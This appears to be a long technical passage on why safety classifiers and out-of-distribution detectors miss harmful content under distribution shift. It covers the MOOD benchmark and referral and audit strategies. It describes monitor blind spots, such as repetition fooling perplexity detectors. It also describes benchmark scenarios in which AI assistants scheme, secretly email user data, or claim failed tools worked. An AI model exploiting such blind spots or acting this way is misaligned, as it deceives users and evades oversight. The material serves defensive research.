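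Ranking by score is much less useful when nearly all the scores are tied. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards that handle both images and text. One writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. With the false-positive rate held to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. The other, which gives only a label, had smoother scores, with an expected calibration error of 4.3% that fell to 1.5% after temperature scaling.

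Confidence ranks errors well when the classifier has learned something relevant about the difficult messages, such as two cues that point in opposite directions. It ranks them badly when a harmful message contains no cue the classifier has learned, or when a spurious feature outweighs everything else. In the toy example, harmful messages with neither the threat nor the trigger word get a score of 0.01. They make up 1% of harmful messages on the training source and 18% on the new service.

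Lek and colleagues count overconfident errors, meaning wrong decisions made with confidence above 90%. In safety triage, the most harmful of these are usually misses. If a classifier gives a harmful message a score of 0.4, a system that refers uncertain messages for review can still catch it. At 0.01, the message passes along with most harmless traffic, and lowering the threshold enough to catch it would flag much of that traffic too.

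When a classifier confidently raises a false alarm, the person affected may complain or a reviewer can correct it. A confident miss usually produces no new label, so it stays in the operator's records as a correct decision.

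## Detecting unfamiliar input, and the limits of doing so

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each message a score meant to measure how much it differs from the training data. An operator may add one because the classifier's confidence doesn't measure this. The system can then refer messages with high scores to a reviewer, whatever label the classifier assigned.

The operator usually has only familiar messages for setting the detector's threshold, and a common setting lets 95% of them pass. Researchers then report the share of unfamiliar messages that also pass, which would be 95% for a detector that scored messages at random. They also report the AUC, which is the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar message as less familiar than a random familiar one.

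Most detectors use one of four measures, each applied to a single message. Detecting a shift across a whole batch of messages is a separate task.

### Maximum softmax probability

The simplest detector reuses the classifier's confidence as a measure of familiarity:

familiarity = max over k of p(k | x),

where p(k | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to label k for text x. With two labels, this is the larger of p and 1 − p. The detector treats a message as unfamiliar if the value is below a threshold.

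Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using a classifier's highest class probability to detect unfamiliar input, as a starting point for better methods. They warned that the probability is misleading as a measure of confidence, because a network trained on handwritten digits gave images of random noise an average of 91%. Real digits usually scored higher still, so ranking images by this probability helped separate digits from noise, with an AUC of 0.90. On text, the AUC was 0.95 when a classifier trained on film reviews received product reviews, but only 0.75 when a classifier trained on 15 newsgroups received posts from five others.

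This detector would probably treat the teenager's message about hiding "barcodes" as familiar, because the classifier was 98% confident that it was harmless.

### Mahalanobis distance

A second method measures how far a message's activations are from those of the training messages. It comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which also combined the distances from several layers of the network. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses a one-layer version in a guard model:

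1. Run the training messages through the model and record the activations f(x) at one layer, averaged over the tokens.
2. Calculate the mean activations of the safe messages and of the unsafe ones, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the activations vary around these means.
3. For a new message, calculate the distance to each class mean μ: d(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)).
4. Take the smaller distance, and treat the message as unfamiliar if it exceeds a threshold.

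The covariance matrix makes the distance depend on how much each activation normally varies. Suppose one activation has a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, another has a standard deviation of 10, and the two are uncorrelated. A message that differs from the mean by 5 on only the first activation has a distance of 5, while one that differs by 5 on only the second has a distance of 0.5.

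### Perplexity

A language model trained on familiar text can estimate how predictable a new message is. For a message of T tokens, its perplexity is

exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens) ).

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Higher values mean less predictable text. This method doesn't use the classifier, so it can respond to differences that the classifier ignores.

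Perplexity is based on an average over tokens, as some probe scores are, so a short unusual passage may have little effect on the perplexity of a long message. Suppose ordinary tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and five odd ones each have a probability of 0.001. The odd tokens raise the perplexity from 2 to 2.7 in a message of 100 tokens, but only to 2.06 in a message of 1,000.

### Ensemble disagreement

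An ensemble is a set of classifiers trained separately for the same task. If their training data settle how to label a message, they should agree about it, so disagreement may indicate that the message is unfamiliar. One way to measure disagreement uses entropy, which is highest when the labels are equally likely:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

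Suppose two classifiers give a message scores of 0.99 and 0.01. The average score is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each classifier's prediction has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the disagreement, which is the difference between the two entropies, is 0.92 bits. If both classifiers had given a score of 0.5, the disagreement would be zero. Zero is correct for an ambiguous message from the training distribution, but a detector that uses maximum softmax probability would wrongly flag that message as unfamiliar.

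### Different detectors fail on different texts

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues compared two of these methods, maximum softmax probability from an encoder and perplexity from a language model of similar size. The table gives the AUC for some of their tests.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Maximum softmax probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
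| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Film reviews | Yelp reviews | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| MultiNLI | HANS | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| MultiNLI | Reasoning about numbers | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| MultiNLI | The same pairs with "and true is true" added five times | 0.52 | 0.20 |

Maximum softmax probability worked better when new classes appeared (semantic shift), and perplexity worked better in nearly all the tests where the topic or style changed. However, the encoder was slightly more accurate on Yelp reviews than on film reviews, so a system that used perplexity to refer unfamiliar text would have sent reviewers many messages that the classifier could handle.

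On HANS, the test of misleading word overlap, a classifier that relies on the overlap makes confident mistakes, and maximum softmax probability was little better than guessing at detecting unfamiliar input. Perplexity identified the unusual sentence templates almost perfectly. But adding a repetitive phrase made text look more familiar than the training data, because repeated words are easy to predict. Arora and colleagues point out that an attacker could use repetition to get past a detector based on perplexity.

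More recent results also vary with the test data. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested detectors on a small language model trained on the Pile, a large and varied text collection. On Twitter posts, perplexity had an AUC of 0.99 and Mahalanobis distance 0.98. On posts from the forum 4Chan, their AUCs were 0.65 and 0.35, so Mahalanobis distance usually ranked 4Chan posts as more familiar than text from the Pile. The paper's own method reached 0.88 on 4Chan but only 0.68 on a collection of reports. An operator who tested only on Twitter posts would have expected any of these detectors to work almost perfectly.

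### Why unfamiliar input can look ordinary

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such failures are unavoidable for detectors built on an ordinary classifier. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training gives a classifier a reason to learn only the features that separate its own classes.
2. An unfamiliar input can have the same learned features as a familiar one.
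3. When that happens, no score calculated from those features can tell the two apart.
4. Doubt about which label is right is different from unfamiliarity, because a familiar input can be ambiguous and an unfamiliar one can get a confident label.
5. So neither distance between features nor uncertainty about labels can reliably identify unfamiliar input.

Training a filter to separate insults from ordinary delivery messages does not require it to learn what distinguishes a message about self-harm from one about a late parcel. If neither message contains an insult, the two may produce nearly the same activations.

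Most of the evidence comes from images. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.537, only slightly better than guessing, although people can easily tell dogs from cats.

Even when the features contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar input, a detector has to use the right ones. Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images themselves to select the most informative directions in the features, which improved the AUC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so an operator couldn't choose them in advance.

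One study compared ambiguous familiar images with unfamiliar ones to separate label uncertainty from unfamiliarity. Networks were uncertain about familiar photographs that contained several objects and so had more than one correct label, and this uncertainty distinguished them from unfamiliar images with an AUC of only about 0.6. Networks were also confident about many pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of their classes. When the threshold for maximum softmax probability was set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar images across 14 networks and three unfamiliar collections.

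The text experiment used one model, BART, fine-tuned on MultiNLI. At the same setting, 95% to 96% of SNLI examples passed as familiar under four uncertainty scores, which is no better than random scoring. For QNLI, a set of questions paired with Wikipedia sentences, the figure is 83% to 88% in the detailed results but above 92% in the main text.

Much of the confidence on SNLI was probably justified, because SNLI has the same task and labels as MultiNLI. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, an encoder trained on MultiNLI lost only 4.4 points of accuracy on SNLI. QNLI is a better example of the problem because its task is different and none of BART's three labels was designed for it.

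The argument shows that these detectors can fail whatever scoring formula they use, but neither the argument nor two text datasets are enough to estimate how often they will fail on a particular service.

### Ensembles, larger models and training on outliers

Li and colleagues also consider the usual proposals for fixing these detectors, including ensembles, which measure uncertainty about which classifier the training data support. That uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, and with unlimited data it would disappear even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In a small image experiment that approximated this uncertainty, detection got worse as the training set grew.

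Combining feature distances with label uncertainty helped on some image collections, but not consistently. Larger models did better because they learn more features, but even the largest couldn't separate all the unfamiliar images from the familiar ones. Li and colleagues estimated the best possible performance by training a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, and its AUC was still more than five points below perfect. They call the remaining error irreducible, but their classifier was linear, and a more flexible one might have reduced it.

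Another proposal is to train the classifier on outliers, meaning examples from outside the familiar classes. The classifier can learn either to be uncertain about them or to put them in an extra class. In one test, the familiar classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the extra class contained cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

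Training for uncertainty on outliers improved the detection of most new classes, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the familiar classes. In safety triage, similar training could help a classifier detect a new kind of harm but make it less accurate on familiar abuse in a new style.

### Improbable text and unfamiliar text

Perplexity avoids part of the argument because it doesn't depend on a classifier's features. A language model estimates p(x), the probability of a text under the familiar distribution. But by Bayes' rule, the probability that a text is out-of-distribution depends on the ratio

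p(x | OOD) / p(x).

A developer can't estimate how likely a message is under another source without examples of unfamiliar input. A rare but harmless message can have a low probability under the training distribution, p(x), without being more likely under any other source.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with familiar numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones drawn from a curve of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar numbers scores unfamiliarity by distance from 0, so −2 gets the same score as 2. With a standard deviation of 1, this gives an AUC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly placed the familiar numbers far to the left would score larger numbers as more unfamiliar, and its AUC would be about 0.92. The less accurate model detects the unfamiliar numbers better in this case, but nobody could know that without knowing where those numbers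 lie.

*Trust The Typical* (2026) is more optimistic. It treats safe use as typical use, and its method learns the distribution of safe use from safe examples alone. It describes jailbreaks and prompt injections as out-of-distribution by definition because they must deviate from natural language. That may be true of a request written in code, but a plainly worded request for help with a crime is natural language. An unusual message can also be harmless, like much of the slang and technical language that classifiers wrongly flag.

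Typicality also depends on which property the developer measures. Li and colleagues give the example of points drawn from a bell curve in many dimensions. The point at the centre has the highest probability density. It is very atypical in its distance from the centre, because nearly all the drawn points lie far away, but typical in the average of its coordinates.

### Why familiar data cannot fix the boundary

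Suppose a developer has 10,000 messages from a delivery service, none of which mentions a food allergy. Allergy questions might still belong to the training distribution. If they make up one in 100,000 of the service's ordinary messages, a sample of this size has a 90% chance of containing none. Alternatively, the service's ordinary messages might never include them, and they might come only from a new group of users. The sample can be identical in both cases, so any method that learns from it alone will treat allergy questions the same way in both and be wrong in one.

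One rare topic would hardly affect the error rate, but the exact wording of almost every long message is new. So the developer has to assume which new messages are similar to those in the sample, and the sample can't confirm that assumption.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove formal versions of this limit in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the best rule available to it as the amount of data grows. The algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration, at a rate that doesn't depend on the combination.

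Detection cannot be learned across every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions if the set of candidate rules allows more than one way of dividing familiar from unfamiliar inputs. This is because the two distributions can overlap, and when the same text can come from either one, no rule can classify it correctly in both cases.

Detection can still be unlearnable when the two distributions never produce the same input. Fang and colleagues prove this under three conditions:

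- For every input, at least one available rule would label it unfamiliar.
- The set of rules has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different ways it can divide a set of inputs.
- There is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept as familiar.

Neural networks of fixed size usually have a finite VC dimension, which is enough to guarantee learning in ordinary classification but not in out-of-distribution detection. Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUC, so ranking inputs instead of applying a fixed threshold doesn't remove the problem.

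They also prove that if only finitely many familiar distributions are possible and the set of inputs is bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single rule is nearly the best against every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. Detection can also be learnable when there are finitely many possible inputs and the set of rules is rich enough. Text of limited length meets this condition on inputs, but that helps little in practice, because a method that memorised familiar messages would need a training set comparable in size to the number of possible messages.

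### What stronger assumptions make possible

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learning from uniform to non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires one sample size large enough for every distribution under consideration, while non-uniform learnability lets the required sample size depend on the distribution, which the developer doesn't know in advance. The algorithm must still eventually stop and, with high probability, return a nearly optimal rule.

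Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is not learnable, even in this weaker sense, if the only assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. If a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α). When 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, that limit is 9%, compared with a 10% error from accepting every input.

Detection becomes non-uniformly learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every input that the familiar source can produce. A detector can then accept any new input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training data grow. If the familiar region also has a known maximum size, the developer can calculate in advance how much data is enough.

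Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar results when the distributions don't overlap and the probability density of either one changes smoothly. They suggest that OOD detectors often work in practice because real data have properties like these.

Whether a message counts as unfamiliar depends on how the developer measures its distance from the training data. Posts in another language may be far from English delivery chat in any reasonable representation. But "I need to hide my barcodes" could come from a shop assistant or from a teenager who self-harms, and the distance between their messages is zero if it is based only on the text. An attacker can also write harmful messages that are close to familiar ones.

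### The MOOD benchmark

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OOD detectors help guard models find new kinds of harm. Existing guard models are trained on such broad data that it is hard to find harms they have never seen, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on 85,164 labelled conversations that deliberately left out seven kinds of harm. Their benchmark, MOOD, concerns the behaviour of AI assistants, so it tests conversations rather than single user messages.

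Four of the unseen kinds have unusual prompts:

- **Jailbreaks:** the assistant answers a harmful request that the user has disguised, for example by writing it in a simple cipher.
- **Missing tools:** a software tool fails or doesn't exist, and the assistant pretends that it worked. In one case, the assistant announces that it has created a playlist after receiving an error message.
- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant secretly takes an extra action. When a user asks whether 17 is a prime number, it also emails the user's data to somebody else.
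- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes a program with a security hole.

The other three have ordinary prompts but unusual replies. In "scheming", the assistant's written reasoning contains a plan to harm the user without being noticed. In "extreme sycophancy", it flatters the user lavishly, and in "controlling", it subtly pushes the user towards harmful behaviour.

Feng and colleagues used a language model to check that examples of the unseen kinds were rare in the training data. The highest match rate was 7.8%, for the "controlling" kind, though they attribute most matches to the language model's mistakes.

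They set each threshold so that the system flagged 1% of 2,160 safe conversations from the familiar source. To combine a guard model with a detector, they added the two scores:

combined score = guard score + λ × OOD score.

They chose the largest weight λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar harm, so the unseen kinds played no part in the choice.

### Recall on familiar and unseen harm

The table gives recall for a guard model based on the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. The average over the seven unseen kinds is calculated from the published figures.

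| Kind of harm | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
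| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven unseen kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that the two detectors raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%, but their average includes familiar kinds of harm. For the unseen kinds alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%, which is a slightly larger gain but leaves recall lower.

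An ensemble of five guard models averaged 29.5% on the unseen kinds, slightly less than a single model did. The five models' scores were highly correlated, so they rarely disagreed about unfamiliar conversations.

The detectors hardly helped with deceptive tool use or insecure code. Only a few tokens in the tool conversations were unusual, and the perplexity detector's averaging obscured them. The weighted sum may also be partly responsible, because a very low harm score from the guard model can cancel out a large distance from the training data. A system that flagged a conversation whenever either score was high might catch more of these cases, though it would need stricter thresholds to keep false alarms at 1%.

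The figures for missing tools are uncertain because the project's *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* lists recall of 17.4% for the guard model with Mahalanobis distance, while the paper lists 2.7%. The other figures for this combination are almost the same in both sources. Even at the higher recall, the combination misses more than four in five cases.

Feng and colleagues also report that adding detectors improved recall more than using a guard model 20 times as large. Their published averages support this for Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, but not for Gemma 2. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with both detectors averaged 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion version alone. The two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with both detectors averaged 34.8%, compared with 40.4% for the 27-billion version alone.

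### Training on more kinds of harm

A developer could instead add more kinds of harm to the training data and hope that the guard model generalizes to kinds it hasn't seen. Feng and colleagues tested this by training on the original data plus six of the seven kinds of harm missing from it, then testing on the seventh, much like a leave-one-dataset-out test.

The comparison was a set of separate guard models, each trained with only one of the six kinds of harm added. A conversation counted as caught if any of them flagged it. If the model trained on all six did better than this set, the variety itself must have helped, beyond any similarity between two particular kinds.

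| Kind of harm left out | Original guard | Any of six guards with one added kind | One guard with six added kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

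Variety clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls but made little or no difference elsewhere. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on variety alone. But the comparison may understate its benefit, because the six separate models each had a 1% false-positive rate. Together they could flag up to 6% of safe conversations, while the single model flagged 1%.

The single model's recall averages 51.8% over the seven kinds, well above the 39.2% that the original guard model achieved with two detectors. Some of this gain comes from training on one form of deceptive tool use, which helped with the other. Results also varied between models, with recall on hidden tool calls at 40.7% for the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model but only 0.5% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Still, where a developer can obtain examples of related harms, these results favour training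 on them over relying on an OOD detector.

### False alarms on harmless Swahili

A 1% false-positive rate on familiar conversations doesn't measure how often a system flags harmless conversations unlike them. Feng and colleagues therefore translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. The system flagged 10.9% when the guard model was combined with perplexity and 98.4% when it was combined with Mahalanobis distance.

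Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector cut its false alarms to 7.6%, with no loss of average recall on the harmful test sets. This is encouraging for an operator who notices the new language and can confirm that the examples are harmless. But none of the harmful test sets was in Swahili. Making Swahili familiar to the detector may also make it less likely to flag harmful Swahili messages, which the guard model would then have to catch without having trained on that language.

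Even a small amount of unfamiliar traffic can change the overall false-positive rate. If 1% of a service's harmless conversations were as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones, the system with both detectors would flag 97.8% of that 1%, and its overall false-positive rate would rise from 1% to about 2%. The guard model alone, with its threshold lowered to allow 2% false alarms on familiar conversations, has a published average recall of 44.1%, compared with 45.7% with both detectors at 1%. On such a service, lowering the threshold would give nearly the same benefit as adding the detectors. Perplexity alone would be a better choice, because it has a published average recall of 43.1% and would raise the overall false-positive rate only to about 1.1%.

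### Whether MOOD answers the objection

Feng and colleagues conclude that OOD detection should be a crucial part of monitoring, while Li and colleagues consider the standard methods fundamentally flawed. Their results conflict less than their conclusions do. Li and colleagues accept that detectors sometimes do well on benchmarks, so better recall on jailbreaks doesn't refute their criticism. Feng and colleagues use the detectors only to supplement a guard model, where they can be useful even if they aren't reliable.

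MOOD mostly supports Li and colleagues on the reasons for failure. When Feng and colleagues plotted the guard model's activations, familiar conversations lay mainly along a line from safe to unsafe. Examples of sycophancy and controlling also lay along that line, although the model had not been trained on them. They explain that a model's activations can lose distinctions that didn't matter in its training data. This is essentially the first step of Li and colleagues' argument, observed in a language model.

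The Swahili test shows a different limit. The Mahalanobis detector correctly flagged unfamiliar text that was harmless, but it missed nearly all the insecure code. Even with a perfect OOD detector, a reviewer would have to decide which unfamiliar messages are dangerous.

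## Referral, sampling and retraining as safeguards

No detector reliably identifies which messages a classifier gets wrong, so an operator has to limit the damage in other ways. It can send doubtful messages to a reviewer, read a sample of the messages the classifier passed, watch overall traffic for changes, and retrain the classifier on the failures it finds.

### Selective classification

In selective classification, a classifier gives each message a label and a confidence, and leaves the message undecided if the confidence is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of messages that the classifier decides, and risk is its error rate on those messages. If it decides 900 of 1,000 messages and gets 18 of them wrong, coverage is 90% and risk is 2%. A higher threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers risk.

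When harmful messages are rare, even a classifier that passes every message has a low risk, so the operator also needs to know what share of harmful messages get through.

Like the Gemini cascade, a triage system can use two thresholds and refer only the messages that score between them. It passes those below and blocks those above. The best thresholds depend on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a miss costs M, a wrongful block costs B and a review costs R, and the reviewer is always right. For a message with probability p of being harmful, passing it costs pM on average and blocking it costs (1 − p)B. Referral is therefore the cheapest choice when

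R/M < p < 1 − R/B.

If a wrongful block is 5 times as bad as a review, and a miss is 100 times as bad, the operator should refer every text that scores between 0.01 and 0.8. This assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities, which they often aren't after a shift.

*SafeBehavior* (2025) uses a symmetric band, from τ to 1 − τ, to check a chatbot's replies. If a reply falls in the band, the system has the model rewrite it to remove the harmful parts, rather than accepting or rejecting it. A symmetric band is harder to justify for triage, where a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm.

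Referral also reduces the harm from false alarms. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage system that escalates some harmless requests the company's previous system might have refused.

### Confident misses never reach the reviewer

The toy classifier that relied on a threat and a trigger word shows how much referral can help and where it stops helping. Suppose that on the new service, where the trigger word no longer predicts harm, the operator passes anything scoring below 0.05, blocks anything above 0.95 and refers the rest.

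| | Training source | New service |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages blocked | 76% | 8% |
| Harmful messages referred | 23% | 74% |
| Harmful messages passed | 1% | 18% |
| Harmless messages blocked | 1% | 2% |
| Harmless messages referred | 23% | 26% |

This classifier caught 10% of the harmful messages on the new service with a single threshold of 0.5. Using two thresholds and a perfect reviewer raises that to 82%, because most of the harmful messages contain conflicting cues, so they get middling scores and go to the reviewer.

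The other 18% contain neither cue and pass with a score of 0.01, like most harmless messages, so even a perfect reviewer never sees them. Any system that uses the classifier's own score to decide what to refer will also miss harmful messages that score this low.

### Learning when to abstain

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied an early version of this problem in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained BERT to answer questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset, then tested it on mixtures of half SQuAD questions and half questions from one of five other datasets, which included news and trivia questions.

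BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly and between 18% and 48% of the questions in the other datasets, so declining every unfamiliar question would have discarded many correct answers. A confidence threshold also worked badly, because the same confidence corresponded to lower accuracy on the other datasets. At a confidence of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other datasets.

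Kamath and colleagues trained a second, much simpler model to predict whether BERT's answer was right. Its inputs were BERT's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Half of its training examples came from SQuAD and half from one of the other datasets, excluding the one used in the test. At a risk of 20%, coverage rose from 48% with BERT's own confidence to 56% with the second model. A perfect ranking of BERT's answers would have given 75% coverage.

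A second model trained on SQuAD alone reached 54%, so most of that gain came without the outside data. The outside data helped more when it resembled the test data, such as when both used web snippets. BERT is now old, and a 20% risk would be far too high for safety triage. An operator with labelled mistakes from several sources could still use the method, but I expect it would mainly find mistakes similar to the labelled ones.

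### Random audits of passed messages

To find out how many harmful messages pass, somebody has to read messages that passed. Suppose a share m of them are misses and reviewers read n at random. The chance that they find no misses is (1 − m)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to equal 0.05, which gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − m) ≈ 3/m.

If 0.1% of all messages are harmful, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will miss about one harmful message for every 10,000 messages it passes. Reviewers would need to read about 30,000 randomly chosen passed messages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. At 30 seconds each, that takes 250 hours.

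If an audit of n messages finds no misses, the same formula lets the operator be 95% confident that the share of misses is below about 3/n. The last column applies that limit to a service that passes four million messages a day.

| Clean messages read | Upper limit on the share of misses | Misses a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 40,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 400 |

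Measuring the share of messages that are misses takes far more reading than finding a single miss. For a margin of error of 20% either way, the audit has to find about 100 misses. If one message in 10,000 is a miss, that means reading about a million messages.

An audit also covers only the period it samples. If reviewers read 1,000 messages a day for a month, they will read about 30,000, but only 1,000 of those will come from after a shift that began yesterday. The upper limit for the new traffic is therefore 0.3%. Reviewers also have to be able to recognise a miss. A reviewer who doesn't know that "barcodes" can mean scars will record the teenager's message as clean.

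### Sampling the suspicious messages

Reviewers find more misses per hour if they concentrate on suspicious messages, such as those that scored just below the threshold or came from accounts that other users have reported. Suppose a million passed messages contain 100 misses, 80 of them among the 100,000 most suspicious messages. Reviewers who read 10,000 messages chosen at random would find one miss on average, compared with about seven if they read 9,000 of the suspicious messages and 1,000 of the others.

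The operator can still estimate the total number of misses by weighting each miss found in the sample by the number of messages it represents. In this example, a miss among the suspicious messages counts for about 11 and one among the others counts for 900. The estimate is right on average, but finding just one miss among the others would raise it by 900.

Weighted sampling is worst at finding the misses that the classifier was confident about. Suppose a new slang term raises the number of misses among the 900,000 unsuspicious messages from 20 to 500. The 1,000 messages that reviewers read from this group would have a 43% chance of including at least one miss. A random sample of 10,000 from all messages would include about 9,000 from the group and find about five misses. An operator that weights its sample toward suspicious messages should therefore keep a substantial random sample as well.

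According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful output. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

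Reading the transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged was an efficient way to look for misuse it could recognise, but gives no information about harmful transcripts it failed to flag. Random sampling would also have had trouble ruling these out. Even if a random sample of 30,000 unflagged chats contained no harmful ones, there could still be up to about 13,000 among 133 million.

### Detecting a shift in a batch

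A shift is easier to notice in a batch of messages than in a single one, because ordinary traffic also contains odd messages and a batch averages out that variation. If a classifier normally flags 1% of messages, it should flag about 100 in a batch of 10,000, give or take 10 or 20. If it flags 150, something has almost certainly changed, even if no single message looks unusual.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of testing for such changes by simulating shifts in two image collections, for example by rotating pictures, adding noise or removing part of one class. The best method compared the scores that the classifier already in service gave to new inputs with those it gave to held-out inputs from the training source. It raised an alarm if the largest gap between the two distributions was bigger than chance would explain.

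With 1,000 new images, a test that used the full scores detected 70% of the shifts, compared with 46% for a test that used only the predicted labels. A flag rate is based only on labels, so operators should probably monitor the whole distribution of scores instead.

Shifts were harder to detect when they affected fewer inputs. With 1,000 images, the score test detected 84% of shifts that affected every image and 54% of those that affected one image in ten. Harmful messages make up much less than a tenth of the messages on a typical service. Rabanser and colleagues tested only images, and they don't offer the method as a defence against attackers, who could change the inputs without changing the distribution of scores.

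### What the flag rate can and cannot show

In the earlier precision calculation, 1,000 of a million messages were harmful, and a classifier with 90% recall flagged 10,890. If a new code word halves its recall to 45%, it flags 10,440. The classifier now misses 550 harmful messages instead of 100, but the flag rate falls by only about 4%, which could easily be mistaken for normal daily variation.

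If the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 1.045% at the same time, the flag rate wouldn't change. It also wouldn't change if the operator adopted a new policy while users kept writing the same messages. A stable flag rate is therefore weak evidence that the classifier still works.

A sudden rise is better evidence that something has changed, but it might come from more abuse or from more false alarms. Some changes are harmless. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, the test correctly detected that new photographs showed objects from different angles, but the classifier recognised the objects just as well as before.

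To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, researchers trained a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, labelled the inputs it most confidently called new, and measured the original classifier's accuracy on them. This approximated the accuracy on the new data well, and required labels for only a hundredth to a thousandth of the inputs. After an alarm, an operator could similarly ask reviewers to label a few hundred of the most novel messages. This wouldn't find failures on messages that look familiar, so it can't replace a random audit.

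### Why unlabelled messages are not enough

Labelling is slow, but an operator can't in general estimate the error rate from unlabelled messages alone without making assumptions about the shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even perfect knowledge of the labelled training distribution and of the new texts isn't enough, because the same texts could have different labels.

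Suppose a filter flags every message that contains a threat. On the old service, half of the messages are harmful, and threats appear in 80% of the harmful messages and 10% of the harmless ones. On the new service, the filter flags 17% of messages. The table shows two possible explanations, per 1,000 messages. Under label shift, only the proportion of harmful messages has changed. Under covariate shift, threats have become rarer, but the proportion of harmful messages is unchanged both among messages with threats and among those without.

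| | Old service | New service, label shift | New service, covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 170 | 170 |
| Harmful | 500 | 100 | 302 |
| Misses | 100 | 20 | 151 |
| False alarms | 50 | 90 | 19 |
| Error rate | 15% | 11% | 17% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 50% |

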